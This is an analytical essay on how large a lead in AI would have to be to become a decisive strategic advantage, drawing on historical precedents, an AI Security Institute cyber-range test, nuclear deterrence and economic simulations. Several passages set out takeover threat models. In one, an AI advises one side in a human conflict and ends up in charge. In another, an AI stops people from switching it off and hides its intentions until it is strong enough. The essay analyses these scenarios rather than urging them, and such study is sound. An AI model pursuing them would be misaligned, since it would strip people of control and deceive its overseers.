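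Britain lost its monopoly on the methods within about two decades, but it remained the largest exporter of cotton cloth until Japan overtook it in the 1930s. One person can also carry AI methods from memory. The history suggests a leader could lose its technical secrets and still keep most of the market for a long time, if customers and factories are harder to move than ideas.

The American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted just over four years, from the first test in July 1945 to the first Soviet test in August 1949. Spies gave the Soviet Union enough detail to copy the American plutonium bomb closely, but it still took years to find uranium, build reactors and produce plutonium. Chips are a similar physical requirement in AI, but someone who steals an AI model gets a finished product rather than instructions for building one.

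American companies dominated semiconductors after researchers at Bell Labs invented the transistor in 1947. Bell's parent company licensed the technology widely from 1952. Japanese companies overtook American ones in memory chips in the early 1980s and in total chip sales in 1986. The Japanese companies had licences, government-backed joint research and heavy investment in manufacturing. Sytsma attributes the end of this lead, and of Britain's, to diffusion, imitation and diminishing returns.

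In the same industry, ASML shipped its first machines for printing chips with extreme ultraviolet light in 2010, and 15 years later it still had no commercial competitor. Its advantage depends on thousands of specialised parts and decades of practical experience, so a rival can't get it by hiring a few engineers. AI software has so far been much easier to reproduce. If the best methods came to depend on years of private experiments, a lead in AI could become more like ASML's.

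### When a lead starts to compound

The clearest sign that a lead was becoming decisive would be a hidden gap, measured in ECI points, that grew over several generations of models and that rivals' new models no longer narrowed. Points are a better measure than months because, when the leader is accelerating, a follower that stays the same number of months behind falls further behind in capability. If the gap in months also grew, that would mean the follower was taking longer to catch up, because it had less compute or could no longer learn the leader's methods quickly enough.

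OpenAI's public lead grew from 0.6 points in February 2026 to 2.7 in April, but Google had a larger lead in November 2025 and lost it in 23 days. Outsiders could recognise a longer trend if developers reported, even a few months late, when they finished training each major model and how it scored then.

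## How large a lead must be to be decisive

Whether a lead on the ECI gives power over rivals also depends on weapons, factories, money, allies and how opponents respond. A chess grandmaster almost always beats a good club player from an equal start, but usually loses when starting without a queen. Better AI is like greater skill at chess, but a company or an AI system that took on a government would be like a player missing most of the pieces, because it would start without most of these other resources.

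### Three tests

The size of the lead needed also depends on what counts as winning. Bostrom's test is the hardest to pass because it requires enough superiority to dominate the whole world. The essay *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* makes the test easier to apply. An actor passes if it could keep advancing while stopping everyone else from developing stronger technology than its own, and if it might plausibly choose to do so. A weapon that could kill 99 per cent of humanity might therefore give a decisive advantage to a terrorist group, but not to a democracy, which would never use it. A group of countries could pass without a war, for example by running the only permitted AI project under a treaty that punished violators.

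Sytsma's test for a decisive lead is a lasting economic gap. Such a gap doesn't imply coercion, and Sytsma leaves open whether it would bring political or military dominance. In the simulations, the leader's income is a hundred times the follower's, so a leader that spent a tenth of its income on AI hardware would spend ten times the follower's entire income. But a large economic gap doesn't guarantee military dominance. The American economy is more than ten times the size of Russia's and roughly a thousand times the size of North Korea's, and the United States can't safely disarm either country.

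A third test is superiority in one critical field, such as breaking into computers or tracking submarines, even if the leader is only level with its rivals in everything else. In the discussion of Grace's commentary, Christiano described how the critical field might change. If AI research suddenly became the most valuable activity in the world, a company's share of the world's resources could rise from 0.01 per cent to 90 per cent. He thought this fairly unlikely.

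The three tests give different results for the United States in the late 1940s. It had the only atomic bombs, so it was superior in a critical field. It did not have a lasting economic advantage, because Western Europe and Japan grew faster over the following decades. It is less clear whether it could have dominated the world. One commenter on Grace's post thought it could have bombed Soviet cities and built more bombs before the Soviet Union recovered. Another replied that the Soviet Union had survived losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and might have responded by overrunning the rest of Europe. Some senior American officers argued for a preventive war, but President Eisenhower later rejected the idea because of the number of people it would kill.

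### Small forces that won

Kokotajlo's 2020 essay *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* is the best-known argument that a modest lead can be decisive. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two and a half years later. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor in 1532 with 168 men. Afonso de Albuquerque, who commanded Portugal's forces in the Indian Ocean, took the ports of Goa, Malacca and Hormuz between 1510 and 1515, with at most a few thousand men at a time.

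Kokotajlo argues that these invaders had better technology than their opponents, but not vastly better. They controlled a tiny share of the world's resources, knew little about the places they attacked, and often fought among themselves. If they could still win, a small AI project might also be able to take over in mildly favourable circumstances.

Historians attribute much of the Spanish success to disease and local allies. The Aztecs drove Cortés out of their capital in 1520 and killed hundreds of his men. Smallpox then swept through the city, and Cortés returned the next year with tens of thousands of indigenous allies, many of them from Tlaxcala, an old enemy of the Aztecs. Pizarro arrived at the end of an Inca civil war, which had begun after an epidemic probably killed the previous emperor. The historian Matthew Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003) ranks disease and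 divisions among native peoples as the invaders' greatest advantages, ahead of their weapons. After readers pointed out the importance of disease, Kokotajlo added that the lesson might hold only in times of chaos and disruption.

Disease does not explain Afonso's victories, because people around the Indian Ocean had long lived with the same illnesses as Europeans. But he captured ports and shipping lanes, not inland empires, and he failed to take Aden in 1513 even though he had a kingdom sending him ships. Superior ships and guns let Portugal control much of the sea trade without conquering India, so his case fits the test of dominance in one critical field much better than the test of world domination.

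Kokotajlo doesn't think the conquistadors' local allies weaken the analogy with AI, because an AI could find allies too. Replying to a commenter on Grace's post, he imagined a takeover that looks like a war between human factions, in which an AI advises one side and somehow ends up in charge. The AI would need a much smaller lead for this than for fighting everyone at once. It would also need opponents who were divided and who, like the Tlaxcalans who allied with Cortés, didn't realise what they were helping to bring about.

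The three cases are also all successes. In 1528 the Spanish commander Pánfilo de Narváez marched into Florida with about 300 men, and only four survived. To estimate the chance that a small force with a modest lead wins, one would have to count all such expeditions, including the failures.

### A network that fell to the next model

A small improvement can make a large difference when a task is all or nothing. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulation of the computer network of a company doing sensitive research. In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt to break in, while the newer GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports 11 completed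 runs for GPT-6 Astra and 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI's chief executive had expected the network to last much longer.

Each model started on a computer connected to the network, with no passwords. It had to recover a scrambled form of the main administrator's password, which would give it control of the research systems. AISI gave the models this goal but didn't tell them how to reach it. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools. GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours and cost $429, and GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

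Long attacks can produce this kind of jump because one failed step can ruin the whole attempt. Suppose an attack has 20 steps and the attacker gets one try at each. A model that succeeds at each step 80 per cent of the time completes the attack about 1 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent per step, it completes the attack 82 per cent of the time.

The same two generations look much closer on other tests. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on attacks against real software and hardware. The success rate on hard challenges rose from 17 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol to 39 per cent with GPT-6 Astra, and neither model solved any challenge in the top "elite" category. A leader with GPT-6 Astra would therefore have had a total advantage over a follower with GPT-5.6 Sol on AISI's network, but only about a twofold advantage on Irregular's hard challenges and none on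 the elite ones.

AISI's test was also easier than a real attack. The models' safeguards were off, and so was one of Windows' main protections for stored passwords. Software monitored the network for attacks, but no person or AI responded to its alerts. The network was small, with no real users or old systems. A misconfigured router also let the models pose as machines inside the network, so they could reach protected services without first breaking into the outer computers.

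Zero Energy provides evidence only about taking control of one network that nobody was actively guarding. To disarm a nuclear-armed state, an attacker would have to enter many unfamiliar networks, some cut off from the internet, and stay hidden from people whose job is to find intruders. It would then have to disable the weapons themselves, including those on submarines, all at about the same time and without a rehearsal.

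Defenders can use AI too. In November 2026, large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand in a month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). But Dave Chismon of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre thinks AI helps attackers more, because defenders can't yet use it as freely (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*).

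Even if Chismon is right, a small lead in AI doesn't become decisive, because a follower with a weaker model can still attack the leader. The centre has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, and the attackers didn't need the best AI in the world. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that they exploited familiar weaknesses, often with cheap open models.

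### Weapons that survive a first strike

Nuclear deterrence is the strongest reason to think that a decisive lead over a major power would have to be very large. A country can deter an attack if its leaders are able and willing to retaliate, enough of its weapons would survive, and the retaliation would do damage that the attacker wouldn't accept. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* argues that a leader in AI would have to remove at least one of these conditions. It could try to kill the other country's leadership, destroy every missile and submarine, or protect itself with missile defences and shelters.

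An attacker that is very likely to destroy any one warhead may still fail to destroy them all. Suppose a country has 200 warheads and an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one. On average two survive, and the chance that none survives is only 13 per cent. If the attacker's chance of destroying each warhead rises to 99.9 per cent, the chance that none survives rises to 82 per cent, but the attacker still runs a nearly one-in-five risk of losing at least one city.

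This calculation treats each warhead separately. A cyberattack that exploited a software flaw shared by every launcher could disable them all at once, so it might succeed where 200 separate strikes would not. It might also fail against every launcher, and the attacker couldn't know beforehand which would happen. A country that feared such an attack could build more submarines, go back to older electronics, or prepare to launch as soon as it detected a strike. Launching on warning would make an accidental war more likely, but also make a first strike even riskier.

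### Factories and coalitions

Designing a weapon is only part of making one. The Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people at its peak, and most of them built or ran plants. A new weapon may also require physical experiments, it may fail in its first real use, and armed forces have to learn how to use it. A leader with better ideas but ordinary factories could lose its whole lead while waiting for equipment.

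Physical production is less of an obstacle in some fields than in others. A fleet of drones needs factories, a biological weapon needs a laboratory, and a cyberweapon needs only computers. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* predicts that the first decisive technology will be something people can already foresee, because an early superintelligence would probably develop known ideas before unknown ones. An actor that wanted to dominate would also have good reason to use the first method that worked, before its rivals caught up. Its lead would then need to be only large enough to develop one such method.

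Rivals may act before a lead becomes decisive. A leader with 40 per cent of the world's AI chips could have twice as many as its nearest rival and still have fewer than its rivals combined. The rivals could pool their chips and methods, or refuse to sell the leader parts that it can't make. The paper *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that governments would be strongly tempted to sabotage or bomb a rival's AI project if they thought it was about to give that rival control over them. AI development is currently quite vulnerable to both.

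However, the followers can act in time only if they notice the danger, possibly while the leader's best model is still secret, and agree on who bears the burden. The leader could divide them by offering some of them access to its AI. Cortés, for example, fought the Aztecs with the Tlaxcalans as allies, so he did not have to defeat both together.

### Stopping a leader that is five times richer

Sytsma's simulations give a rough idea of how long a follower can wait before responding to a leader. Sytsma took the runs that ended in a hundredfold income gap and had the follower apply one of two policies from the moment the leader first became five times richer until year 20. *Denial* restricts advanced chips and supply chains to slow the leader's research and hardware growth. *Containment* uses standards and purchasing rules to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets, so that the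 leader gains less from wide use.

The table gives the percentage of these runs in which each policy prevented the hundredfold gap.

| Policy | Strength | With self-reinforcing technology | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial | Weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Denial | Medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Denial | Strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Containment | Weak | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| Containment | Medium | 0.6% | 14.5% |
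| Containment | Strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

Where strong denial failed to prevent the gap, it delayed it by an average of 1.3 years with self-reinforcing technology and 6.9 years without.

The low figure of 11.5 per cent follows partly from how Sytsma defined the policy. Strong denial lowers λx, the rate at which the technology gap feeds its own growth, by 0.06. In the runs with self-reinforcing technology, λx can be as high as 0.5, so most of them remain self-reinforcing even under strong denial. Shutting down the leader's research entirely would work better, but it would be closer to war than to trade policy.

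The 92.8 per cent figure comes from just over 80 runs, so a single run changes it by more than a percentage point. Preventing a hundredfold gap is also a modest success, since a run counts as one even if the leader finishes 60 times richer than the follower. Under strong denial, the leader finished less than 50 times richer in 85.5 per cent of runs without self-reinforcing technology, but in only 8 per cent of runs with it.

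Acting earlier helps most when technology is self-reinforcing. In that case, strong denial prevents a hundredfold gap in about 25 per cent of runs if the follower starts early, but the share falls quickly as the gap widens. Without self-reinforcing technology, strong denial works about equally well across a range of early starting points, and delay clearly reduces the effect of only the weaker versions. Sytsma concludes that timing may matter more than strength, but this seems doubtful when technology is not self-reinforcing, because strong denial then prevents three times as many hundredfold gaps as weak denial from the same starting point.

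These simulations assume that the leader doesn't retaliate and that a much poorer follower can somehow limit the leader's supply of chips. In reality the follower would need to control something the leader can't replace, such as ASML's machines. The model also leaves out alliances, war and loss of control over AI. Alliances would probably help followers, because several of them could enforce the limits together. War could end the contest long before the gap reached a hundredfold. If the leader lost control of its AI, the gap would no longer measure the leader's power.

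### Different thresholds for an AI system, a company and a state

An AI system acting for itself would have to stop people from switching it off and keep its supply of electricity and chips, but it wouldn't have to be richer than its opponents. For now, it would need people to keep working to maintain that supply. Nuclear retaliation might not deter it, since it has no cities to lose. A commenter on Grace's post thought that the United States would refuse a gamble with equal chances of ruling the world and being destroyed, but that an AI with very long-term goals might accept it. Rival governments would also have an unusually good reason to unite against an AI. A small lead might therefore be enough while the AI's intentions remained secret, but far too small once people discovered them.

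A government can take a company's property. Christiano thought it much more likely that others would seize a dominant firm's assets by force than that the firm could start taking the world's resources unpunished. In 2014 he noted that a project with a budget of $1 billion would still be smaller than the world's militaries after a thousandfold rise in productivity. Companies have since come much closer to military budgets. At its third-quarter 2026 rate, Anthropic earns $67 billion a year, so a 40-fold increase would match the world's military spending in 2024, roughly $2.7 trillion.

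That money would not buy an army if a government could freeze the company's accounts. A company's lead is more likely to become decisive if the company gains influence over a government or secretly prepares to use force. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* gives the example of a hidden swarm of drones, which would be valuable only while the state didn't know about it. A company acting against its own government therefore needs secrecy more than a large lead over other AI companies.

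A state can take over a lead that one of its companies has built. It can also reveal a new weapon and still benefit from it, because the threat may be enough to make others back down. But its main rivals may have nuclear weapons, and to override those rivals it would need to be nearly certain that it could prevent retaliation. The largest powers already have military superiority over countries with neither nuclear weapons nor nuclear-armed allies, and even a modest lead in AI would add to it.
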